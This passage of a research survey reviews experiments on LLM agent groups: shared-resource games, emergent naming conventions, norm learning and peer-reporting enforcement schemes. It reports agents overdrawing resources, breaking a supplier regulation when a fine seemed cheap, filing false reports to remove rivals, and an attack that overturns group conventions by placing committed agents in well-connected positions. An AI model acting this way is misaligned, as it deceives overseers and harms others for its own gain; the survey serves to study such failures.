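GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models tested in 2024. The resource lasted all twelve months in 53% of its runs across the three versions, compared with 47% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4-turbo. With most of the other models, the agents emptied the resource in the first month, before they had talked to each other, and ended with about 20 units each. They usually divided it fairly evenly, so these collapses involved little free-riding.

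GPT-4o's cooperation was also fragile. When the newcomer with selfish instructions joined after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33% and equality fell from 94 to 72. In one of the more successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

Piatti and colleagues also had agents consider what would happen if everyone did the same, which philosophers call universalization. They added a line to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months and average gain by 29 units. However, the line also tells the agent how much is too much, in addition to drawing attention to what happens if everyone overfishes.

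In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran eight of the original models in the fishery, three times per set-up. Each model passed or failed as it had in the original study. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted twelve months in every run. This is consistent with their lower original figures, which also covered the two harder versions.

Their results suggest that the stated amount was an important part of the hint. Without the hint, GPT-4o kept the lake healthy but caught only 71 tons per agent, compared with 116 tons when it had the hint. Knowing the safe catch would lead an agent to fish more, whereas a reminder to be considerate is unlikely to. GPT-4o-mini, which Piatti and colleagues had not tested, emptied the lake in the first month without the hint and caught the maximum 120 tons with it.

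Curvo and colleagues also wrote a version in which housemates have to clear rubbish that builds up in a shared house. They kept the arithmetic the same, yet Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake within two months, kept the house liveable for all twelve months. The researchers suggest the models try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. The models may also tend to choose large amounts, which would empty the lake but clean the house.

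Mixed groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent all lasted twelve months. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month and cut back once the others had proposed a limit. With two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, only one run in three lasted. With three or four, the fish stock collapsed almost at once, before persuasion could take effect.

### Newer models, with and without communication

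Piatti and colleagues tested the four models that had survived most often with and without communication, and found that agents overused the resource 22% more when they could not communicate. Just over half of what the agents said was negotiation, and most of the rest was sharing information. About 1% fell into a category that covers both making excuses and punishing. Communication therefore seems to have helped mainly by letting agents agree on a limit. The test could not show whether communication helps models that empty the lake before the first discussion.

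Models released since then have given very different results, depending on the rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery with discussion. Each agent needed 7 tons a month and left the group for good if its catch and savings fell short. In 72.5% of the 40 runs, at least one agent was still fishing after twelve months, and in 52.5% no agent had starved. A lake that holds 100 tons can supply 50 a month and five agents need only 35, so many of these groups failed even though the lake could have supplied enough for everyone.

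*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that, without communication, agents running Qwen3.5-35B lasted an average of 5.6 months in the fishery, 2.6 in the pasture and 1.4 on the polluted river. But *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports that GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and even GPT-4o-mini survived every run of a similar game, also without communication. Of the six models in its main comparison, only o4-mini sometimes failed, surviving 40% of the time.

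An agent gives up much less by holding back in Borah's game than in GovSim. Four agents draw on a pool of $120 that doubles each round up to that limit. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, but each agent also receives a quarter of whatever remains. Taking $3 therefore reduces the agent's own share by 75 cents, leaving it a net gain of 25 cents. In GovSim, an agent keeps everything it catches and earns nothing that month from fish left in the lake. This difference may be why GPT-4o-mini could sustain the pool but not the lake.

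Whether agents conserve a resource also depends on how scarce it is. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents ran households that stored solar power and shared an energy reserve, again without communication. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents all kept the reserve healthy when it could replace at least that much. When it could replace at most 10 or 9.2, they all overdrew it, although they could have switched off some appliances or put more of their daytime surplus into the reserve. A model that conserves a resource when it is abundant may therefore overdraw it when conserving it requires a sacrifice.

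None of these 2026 experiments compares the same model with and without communication, so they do not show how much current models depend on it.

### Telling agents whom to like and trust

Agents' beliefs about one another can matter as much as whether they can talk. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements to GovSim agents' instructions about their relationships with one another. Each pair received a score of 1 or −1 for their attitude to each other, their trust in each other's statements, or their response to each other's proposals. The rules and the discussions stayed the same.

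The researchers combined survival, overuse, gain and equality into a score out of 100. They compared four models in groups of three under each kind of relationship. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, groups with only positive relationships scored clearly higher than groups with only negative ones. The difference for GPT-4.1 was about 80 points.

Telling agents to like one another is not a dependable remedy, however. Compared with instructions that did not mention relationships, describing positive ones helped Llama-3.3-70B in several arrangements, made little difference to GPT-4.1 in groups of five, and sometimes made GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B do worse. Even describing every relationship as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, which may be because mentioning a relationship leads a model to treat it as relevant.

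### When agents do not know the payoff rule

GovSim agents know exactly how the fish grow back, and the models' training data may have included similar games. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a setup in which agents aren't told the rule that connects actions to payoffs. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing and has to learn from experience how its catch depends on that effort and on the number of fish. It also has to eat a fixed amount each round.

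After fishing, each agent sees a summary of what a few others did and how they fared. It can give up some of its own resources to punish one of them, and it can imitate those that did well. Every agent then proposes a norm in ordinary language, the group votes, and the program shows every agent the winning text. The agents decide what counts as breaking the norm. A run ends when no fish are left or the first agent starves, so an agent can fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

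Gupta and colleagues varied how fast the fish grew back and the agents' initial beliefs. An altruistic agent might initially believe that it should preserve the lake for future generations, and a selfish one that it should maximise its catch while fish are abundant. They ran each of seven models ten times in each condition, for up to 50 rounds per run.

| | Altruistic start | Selfish start |
|---|---|---|
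| **Slow-growing fish** | Larger models last longer; smaller ones collapse early | Larger models collapse sooner; smaller ones also collapse early |
| **Fast-growing fish** | Smaller models sometimes fish too little and starve | Smaller models often last longer; DeepSeek-R1 often reaches round 50 |

With fast-growing fish, DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model. It quickly adjusted the norms it proposed, and late in the run it cautiously raised the recommended effort. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting beliefs, and GPT-4o hardly changed its norms. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival in this environment, compared with about 2% for starting beliefs. With slow-growing fish, the only two models that differed significantly were GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

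The researchers also tested groups from three of the models with imitation, voting or both removed. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, and groups that could only imitate lasted 17.6. Groups that could only vote lasted 27.1 rounds, or 38.2 if they started out selfish, and sometimes outlasted groups that could do both. Imitation can backfire because the agents that look most successful in the short run may be the ones that overfish. Voting alone helped GPT-4o groups, which lasted 16.7 rounds, much less than groups of the other two models, which averaged 32.3.

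These comparisons don't test the effect of punishment. Gupta and colleagues turned punishment off only in a preliminary simulation with simple rule-following agents, whose cooperation then declined quickly. It is unknown how much punishment contributed to the language models' results.

### Laws that agents write and vote on

An agent can ignore a norm that it voted for, since the norm is only a text. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, argue that well-behaved agents can still ruin a shared resource, and that designers should therefore plan the group's institutions as well. Rehm left that job to the agents. In GovSim-SelfGovern, they write laws as short Python programs that can cap catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member. Each proposal goes through these steps:

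1. The program runs the law on a copy of the fishery. If the law is invalid, for instance because it creates fish from nothing, the author gets an error message and up to two chances to repair it.
2. The agents see a summary of the law and a preview of its immediate effects.
3. They vote, and a majority is enough to pass it.
4. The program applies the law every month from then on.

Rehm tested this in three lakes. The first always holds 100 tons. The second shrinks until it holds 65 tons and can supply 32.5 tons a month, so five agents that together need 35 have to save in advance. The third shrinks to 56 tons and can supply only 28 a month. The table shows how often a group lasted twelve months without anyone starving. A group that expelled a member still counts as a success by this measure.

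| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

In the abundant lake, Rehm paired each run that had laws with one that didn't. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3 only the group without them did. Taken alone, this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes it likelier that at least one would look significant by chance. Correcting for this raises p to 0.21, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. Laws brought no significant gain in either shrinking lake.

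When the lake holds 56 tons, it can feed exactly four agents, so expelling one member early enough would save the rest, provided they kept the lake full. Across the three lakes, about 370 of the agents' 2,171 proposals would have expelled a member named in the preview, but only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of the proposals to cap catches. Some refusals were sensible, since expelling anyone from the abundant lake is pointless.

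In the smallest lake, agents often proposed too many expulsions at once. Of the 118 proposals there that named someone to expel, 91 would have removed two or more agents, often including the proposer. The agents facing expulsion could vote, and they supported these proposals only 6% of the time. Self-protection only partly explains the low support, because the agents that would have stayed supported them just 18% of the time.

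Rehm took an expulsion law from an earlier run and found that agents were much more likely to vote for it if it took effect later. When the law expelled an agent immediately, and the preview named that agent, 8% of votes were in favour. When it would expel someone only in a later month, and the preview showed nobody leaving, 55% were in favour. Most voters in the second case understood what they were approving, since two thirds of their explanations mentioned the expulsion. A follow-up suggests that the delay mattered more than the missing name, because an immediate expulsion won only 15% of votes when the preview said that one agent would go but didn't name it.

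These results provide little evidence about whether agents would punish an overfisher, because the proposals aimed to reduce demand by expelling members, often without accusing them of anything. When Rehm told voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the expelled agent would not survive lowered support by only 10 points. Fair procedure seems to affect the models' votes more than harm does, at least on this law.

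In another version of the smallest lake, the group started with 100 tons in a common treasury. Five agents that keep this lake full fall short of the food they need by at most 7 tons a month, or 84 over the year, so the reserve could cover the whole shortfall and no agent had to be sacrificed. The agents still had to pass a law to share it out. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and in 10 of the 11 successful runs all five agents stayed to the end. Proposals to expel members almost disappeared. But 29 of the 40 groups still failed with enough food in store, and the agents overfished about as much as they did without the reserve.

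Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting also raised success to 27.5%, though here all 11 successes involved expelling members. The agents passed more than ten laws per run instead of fewer than four, and they overfished less. This is further evidence against the claim that reasoning generally makes models less cooperative.

Giving one agent the power to pass laws alone raised the success rate to only 15%, which was not a significant improvement, even though every proposal to expel someone now passed. The expulsions may have come too late. Across the experiments in the smallest lake, all 7 groups that first expelled someone in the first three months succeeded, compared with 1 of the 6 that waited until the seventh month or later. But groups healthy enough to act early may have been more likely to survive anyway.

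### Greed, miscalculation and failure to anticipate others

An agent that takes 20 tons from a full lake may have any of three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | What lies behind the overfishing | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Greed | The agent knows the harm but puts its own catch first | Changing what it gains or what it values |
| Miscalculation | The agent does not know how much is sustainable | Telling it the sustainable amount |
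| Failure to anticipate others | The agent knows the limit but overlooks what others will take | Helping it predict their catches, or letting the group agree on them |

Piatti and colleagues favoured the explanation that models did not think through how their own catches would affect the group. They tested each model on several skills, with 150 problems per skill. When models chose a catch without discussion, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Accuracy on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival between models. But accuracy at working out the sustainable catch from beliefs about other agents accounted for 82%, and stronger models tended to do better on every test. These correlations therefore cannot show whether the models failed because of poor arithmetic or poor prediction.

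The universalization hint is better evidence because it changed the agents' information but not their payoffs. GPT-4o-mini's large improvement makes pure greed an unlikely explanation for its earlier collapse, since a greedy agent could have ignored the hint. Miscalculation and failure to anticipate others both remain possible explanations, because the hint gave the safe amount and mentioned the other agents in the same sentence.

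Borah tested greed and calculation more directly by making one agent a king. The other three choose first and can take up to $30 each. The king sees what they took and can then take everything that is left. GPT-5 survived every run among equals but none with a king. GPT-4o-mini's survival rate also fell from 100% to zero, and its king took an average of 96% of what remained in the first round. Yet GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly in a separate test of choosing a sustainable amount. All six models also correctly identified restraint as more profitable over several rounds at least 92% of the time.

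Borah concludes that the dominant agent's behaviour, not faulty reasoning, caused these collapses. Ignorance of the arithmetic is certainly a poor explanation, but so is simple greed. Suppose each peasant takes $15, leaving $75. A king that takes it all earns $25 and ends the game. A king that takes only $15 earns $20 a round, or $240 over twelve rounds. Taking everything makes sense for a selfish king only if it gives little weight to later rounds or expects the peasants to ruin the pool anyway. A model can also give the right answer in a test and fail to use it in the game.

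Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues separated selfishness from impatience by calculating how selfish households would use the same energy reserve. Households that gave the next round 95% of the weight of the current one preserved the reserve in every condition. Those that gave it 90% overdrew the reserve when it was scarce. It then averaged 36% below its most productive level in the milder shortage and 58% below in the more severe one. With the language models, it averaged 13–36% and 39–58% below that level, so they behaved much like impatient selfish households.

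However, the models may not be inherently impatient. A weight of 90% is also right for a patient agent that expects the game to last ten rounds on average, and 95% is right for one that expects twenty. The researchers did not tell the agents that the run would last 24 rounds. They also did not tell them the most productive level, so some of the overuse could have been miscalculation.

Yuan and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B predict what the other agents would do before choosing how much to take. Average survival across the three versions of GovSim rose only from 3.2 months to 3.9. When agents instead inferred the intentions behind the others' actions, survival fell to 2.0 months, below the original 3.2. The researchers explain that an agent that expects others to take a lot has a reason to take its share first. This fits the second method better than the first, which helped slightly. Predicting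 overuse does not prevent it unless the agents can also agree on a limit.

With a third method, agents running the same model lasted 10.2 months. Each agent first asked whether the group had to divide the resource, then took the share that matched its label, from A0 to A4. The agents still could not talk, and the payoffs had not changed. Much of the earlier overuse therefore came from the agents having no common way to divide the resource, which made it a coordination problem as well as a social dilemma.

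Experiments that change only what agents value can isolate greed, though not necessarily the greed a model has by default. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, hostile GPT-4.1 agents did much worse than friendly ones. Both had the same arithmetic, so miscalculation cannot explain the difference, but the hostile agents' instructions told them to take the hostility into account. The votes in Rehm's study provide evidence of self-interest without such an instruction. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own proposals 85% of the time when a preview showed that another agent would be expelled, and 3% of the time when it showed that they would be expelled themselves.

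A cleaner test would change one thing at a time. If a model overfishes when it has the lake to itself, the cause can't be greed at others' expense or a failure to anticipate them. If it conserves the lake alone but overfishes in a group, the experimenter can tell it the sustainable catch and, separately, replace its neighbours with programs whose catches it knows in advance. If it still overfishes after both changes, the likely cause is greed or impatience, and varying the announced length of the game would help to separate them. Perolat and colleagues compared lone reinforcement-learning agents with groups of them, but none of the experiments with language models described here runs the whole sequence.

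## Conventions in groups of language models

When Yuan and colleagues labelled their fishing agents A0 to A4, the agents could divide the lake without talking, but the researchers had supplied the labels. Most evidence on whether language models can settle on a shared arrangement by themselves comes from the naming game, in which an agent's only task is to choose the same name as its partner.

### The naming game

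Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 copies of one model. Each interaction has four steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees ten letters in shuffled order and a record of its own last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points it earned.
3. Both agents choose a letter at the same time.
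4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.

The instructions describe a game between two players. They do not mention a group or a change of partners, and no player earns anything for group-wide agreement.

Agents that choose at random match, on average, one time in ten and lose 35 points per interaction. Once everyone uses the same letter, each agent gains 100 points per interaction. If one agent then switches alone, it and its partner each lose 50 points, so the shared letter is a convention by the payoff test in the first section.

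The researchers tested four models, and groups of each one reached agreement. Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 rounds. A round contains as many interactions as there are agents, so each agent had played about 30 times by then. The older Llama-2-70B took longer. With Llama-3-70B, groups of 200 agreed in about as many rounds as small ones, and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

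### Preferences that appear only in groups

Some letters became the convention more often than others, although each should do so about equally often if all are equally good. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. Llama-3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference, but all 40 groups of Llama-3.1 agents settled on M.

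The preference for M comes from how agents react to matches and mismatches. After a match, a Llama-3.1 agent almost always repeats its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. These reactions are nearly the same for both letters, but reactions to two mismatches in a row differ. An agent that played M and then Q, and mismatched both times, next chooses M 85% of the time, while an agent that mismatched on Q and then M chooses Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, M's expected share of choices has risen to 56%. Agents then encounter M more often, match on it more often and repeat it, until no agent plays Q.

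The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied much larger groups. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five interactions can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these records to simulate agents without running the model again. They used eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", from a test for stereotypes.

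Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes reversed it. A single Llama-3.1 agent was more likely to choose "straight" than "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as group size increased. Chance events early on can decide which convention wins in a small group, but the model's tendencies usually decide it in a large one. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal the outcome for groups of either size.

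### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly groups held to a convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only successful matches on one letter. They then replaced some members with committed agents that always played the other letter. M is the stronger letter, the one that groups tended to choose on their own.

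| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the stronger letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Two thirds of a group is a majority, and Llama-3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Based on the payoffs, agreement on Q should be as stable as agreement on M, so equilibrium accounts of convention do not fully predict what language models do.

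A simple calculation shows how a minority can change a group's convention. Suppose ordinary agents choose whichever letter most of their last five partners used. If 15% of a large group is committed to the new letter, a few ordinary agents will by chance have met three or more users of it among their last five partners, and they switch for a while. That makes the new letter slightly more common, so a few more agents switch. Its share levels off at about 20% of choices. If more than about 16.5% of the group is committed, the share keeps growing until everyone uses the new letter.

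The threshold in this calculation falls to 11% when agents remember three interactions instead of five. This matters for the comparison between models, because the Llama-3-70B agents remembered three interactions and the others remembered five. The thresholds also depend on how long groups have to change. Most groups had 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might succeed with more time, as in the simulation by Shymanski and colleagues.

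The usual human comparison is a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which a committed minority overturned a group's convention once it made up about 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf gives the human range as 21–25% and found no model within it. Of the twelve small models in Bin Tareaf's study, two changed convention when the minority was nominally 20% of the group, and five needed a minority of 30% or more. Two kept their convention at every size tested, up to 40%, two never formed one, and one did not take the test. The two that changed at 20% come close to the human range, since a fifth of 24 agents is either four (17%) or five (21%). But the models vary so much that the human figure is a poor guide to any particular one.

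In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the recorded choices of four models to simulate 10,000 agents that could interact only with their own contacts. In the most uneven network, the best-connected agents had about 55 contacts on average and the least-connected about four. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if their positions were random and 35% if they held the least-connected positions.

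Well-connected agents have more influence mainly because they take part in about 13 times as many interactions. An attacker would only need to place stubborn agents in well-connected positions, not break into any agent or send it false information. For defenders, *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) forecasts how far a committed minority would shift a group, using only logs of the group's normal behaviour.

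Sparse networks sometimes strengthen conventions. Llama-3.1 groups held their stronger words more firmly in sparse networks than when every agent could meet every other. A large group never agreed on either "young" or "old" when all its agents could meet, but it did when each had only four fixed contacts. Memory also matters, and Passaro and colleagues cite evidence of this from *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), in which 16 agents each played with three fixed partners.

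### Nuisances, reformers and attackers

A committed agent always breaks the convention, but it does not free-ride, because it loses more than the agents that follow the convention. Suppose four of 24 agents are committed to the new letter and the other 20 keep to the old one. An ordinary agent meets a committed one in 4 of every 23 interactions, so its average score per interaction falls from 100 points to 74. A committed agent matches only the other three committed agents, so its average falls from 100 to about −30, a drop five times as large.

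The committed agent therefore has no gain for a fine to cancel. The remedies are to exclude it or change its instructions, as with an agent ordered to keep every token. Agents in the naming game can do neither, because they do not know which agent they are playing.

Persistence does help to distinguish agents committed to a different convention from agents that don't know the group's convention. A newcomer from a group with another convention would probably switch after its first few mismatches, as the Llama-3.1 agents did. An agent that is still using its own letter after 30 interactions either is malfunctioning or has a reason not to switch. The alternative could be better for everyone, like the improved file format in the theory section, or the agent's operator could benefit from the change in some way outside the game.

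A faulty agent, a reformer and an attacker leave the same log of choices, and their effects can also be the same. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four committed agents out of 24 left the group in a mixed state, while five were enough to convert everyone. To judge whether such a change is welcome, an observer needs to know what each convention is worth to the group. The naming game cannot show this because both letters earn the same reward.

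### Inferring a norm that nobody has stated

In the naming game, an agent can succeed by copying its recent partners. Social norms are often harder to learn, because an agent must work out which features of others' behaviour matter. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether models that plan a robot's actions follow familiar norms that their instructions don't mention. With Gemini 3 Pro as the planner, describing the relevant parts of the scene improved compliance more than supplying general norms did, so a model may know a norm but fail to notice that it applies.

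*NormGym* uses arbitrary norms instead, such as a ban on leaving by a particular door. A newcomer has a learning period of 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place to pursue its own goals and work out the norm. A red cross appears on any agent that breaks the norm, and at least one of the other agents breaks it in each learning period. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks based on what it believes the norm to be. The shortest route always breaks the norm, and a trial succeeds only if the agent finishes the task without breaking it.

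| Player | Finished without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result on each of 25 norms | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from failing to work out the norm. The human figure uses the best performance on each norm, so it shows that the tasks can be solved, not how well a typical person does. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on queueing norms (succeeding on 67% of trials, compared with 21%) but worse on norms about sharing seats, doors and other limited resources (30%, compared with 48%).

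Models learned most from being sanctioned themselves, less from seeing others sanctioned and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the mistaken rule that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other social groups. It then saw 173 moves that broke this rule without any sanction. Because NormGym sanctions violations automatically, one such move was enough to disprove the rule, but the model dropped it only after receiving a sanction. The rule-inferring agents of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, by contrast, learned mainly by watching. Training a small model to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' moves raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from others' behaviour.

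A group that relies on newcomers to learn its conventions by watching should therefore expect them to break those conventions before learning them. A violation may be weak evidence of a newcomer's intentions, and an early, mild sanction would teach the newcomer more than a long period of observation. Such a sanction is consistent with Ostrom's small first penalties, though sanctions in NormGym are far more reliable than most real ones.

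### When keeping a rule is costly

NormGym offers only limited evidence on temptation, because breaking the norm shortens the route but also brings a penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested temptation more directly, though with a written rule. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. State regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

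When the instructions stated the requirement as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. The fine only equals the extra cost of complying, so with an unlikely audit it is too small to deter an agent that weighs only costs. But such an agent would have had even less reason to comply without a fine. Stating the penalty seems to have led some models to treat the fine as a price for breaking the rule, an effect some experiments have also found in people.

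Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. News of what had happened to other agents, such as one escaping an audit, could also sharply reduce compliance. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its explanation, so the models had rarely overlooked it.

Neither experiment tests whether a model that has inferred an unwritten norm will follow it when breaking it would be advantageous and go unpunished. A model could fail to infer a norm or fail to follow it, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. GPT-5.6 Sol followed most norms once it knew them, while Gemini 3 Flash knew the purchasing rule and often broke it.

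### Whether the agreement is really a convention

Models may agree because their training data describes games like these. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the naming game's instructions. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was the best move, and many predicted that the players would converge. An apparently new convention could therefore be a reproduction of published results. Disguising the letters would not help much, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable.

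Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they asked interpreted the game as being against one partner, not a population. If each agent had kept using its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Published research also doesn't indicate which letter should win, or give agents a reason to abandon a working convention when a minority plays something else.

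The reply is convincing against the idea that models recite a known outcome, but less so against a milder version of the objection. A model may have learned in training to copy whatever has recently worked, and that habit alone could produce both the agreement and its overthrow. The result would still count as a convention. People also learn from others how to coordinate, and Barrie and Törnberg note that economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium in coordination games. On Lewis's account, a convention depends on agents conforming because the others do. The committed-minority experiments test this by changing what the others do, and most groups changed their behaviour in response.

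Shared habits are a more serious problem, because copies of a model can match without responding to one another. When Llama-3-70B agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did groups of them. Bin Tareaf found that in groups of five other models, agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions by choosing the first name in a list that they all saw in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, these groups needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree instead of 50, the earliest point at which the program could detect agreement, so the original speed had come partly from the order of the list. They still agreed much faster than the simplest theoretical agents, which typically need 2,076 interactions, probably because the models still favoured some names over others.

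Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, and their agents showed little or no initial preference between Q and M, so neither list order nor a shared favourite explains that result. But each group consisted of copies of a single model, which react to matches and mismatches in the same way. Agents from different developers may react differently, and these experiments do not show how quickly a mixed group would agree or how large a minority it could withstand.

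## Tests of ways to detect free-riders and norm-breakers

When agents have fixed identities, unlike in the naming game, they can report offenders to whoever runs the system, but some may lie. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested how well reports distinguish rule-followers from rule-breakers when half the agents are bad actors.

### Agents that report one another

The simulations lasted 15 rounds and took place in three environments, with rules adapted from real ones:

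- **Social media.** Between 16 and 64 agents advertise products, and each of 64 simulated users votes for at most one post per round. An agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. The rules come from Meta's advertising standards and ban deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbots.** Between 16 and 64 agents meet in random pairs, answer the same request and compete for the votes of five simulated users. The rules come from OpenAI's policies and ban harmful content and impersonation.
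- **Fishery.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish and can replace at most 225 a round. Each agent can catch up to 100 fish a round. The rules come from a United Nations code of conduct and require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Ye and Steinhardt created four kinds of bad actor. They made one kind by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to the three environments. They told the other three kinds to win at all costs. One of these received only that instruction, another also received a hint that the enforcement system could remove rivals, and the third received an open suggestion to file reports for that purpose. Testing each kind in each environment gave 12 settings. Every agent, good or bad, received the rules.

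In any round, an agent could report others and give a reason. If the system removed an agent, that agent earned nothing from then on. The remaining agents learned which agent had been removed but not who had reported it.

In the simplest scheme, a single report removes its target at once. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good agents did. In the marketer and chatbot environments, they also filed a much higher proportion of false reports, although their training didn't involve reporting. As a result, the scheme removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones there. Some bad agents stated their motive, and one wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition".

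In the fishery, the same fine-tuned model reported mostly real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. A marketer benefits when any rival disappears, honest or not, but a fisher benefits most when the heaviest fishers disappear, because they deplete the shared stock. The rules also forbid heavy fishing, so selfish and honest fishers have reason to report the same agents.

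Visibility may also have helped, since every fisher could see every catch, while a marketer had to judge whether a rival's claims were false. But visibility alone was not enough to make agents truthful. Agents instructed to win at all costs saw the same catches, yet filed so many false reports that the fishery collapsed within three rounds. Offenders were also no more common in the fishery, so a careless report was no more likely to be correct there. In the transcripts that the researchers sampled, their judge flagged 55% of the fishery agents and 56% of the chatbots.

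The bad actors filed false reports at about the same rate however many competitors they had, so it is less clear how carefully they calculated. If 16 marketers share the votes equally, removing one raises everyone else's share by about 7%, but with 64 marketers the gain is under 2%. A calculating agent might still report in both cases, because it loses nothing by reporting in this scheme. A less sophisticated agent might do the same because it doesn't adjust to the size of the group.

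### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five schemes:

1. **Remove at once.** Any report removes its target.
2. **Check first.** A small language model reads the target's last three rounds of actions and the accuser's reason. The system removes the target only if this checker finds a clear violation. A false accuser loses nothing and can try again in the next round.
3. **Remove mistaken accusers.** The checker works in the same way, but if it rejects a report, the system removes the accuser.
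4. **Weigh reports by reputation.** Each report adds the accuser's reputation, a number between 0 and 1, to the target's suspicion score. The checker examines the target only when that score reaches 2/3. Its verdict then raises or lowers the reputation of everyone who contributed to the score.
5. **Escalate the penalty for false reports.** Reputation works as in the previous scheme, except that each false report costs the accuser more than the one before.

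Suppose the checker has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them. With equal weighting, the agent's reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. With escalating penalties and a penalty factor of 3, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, which gives

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

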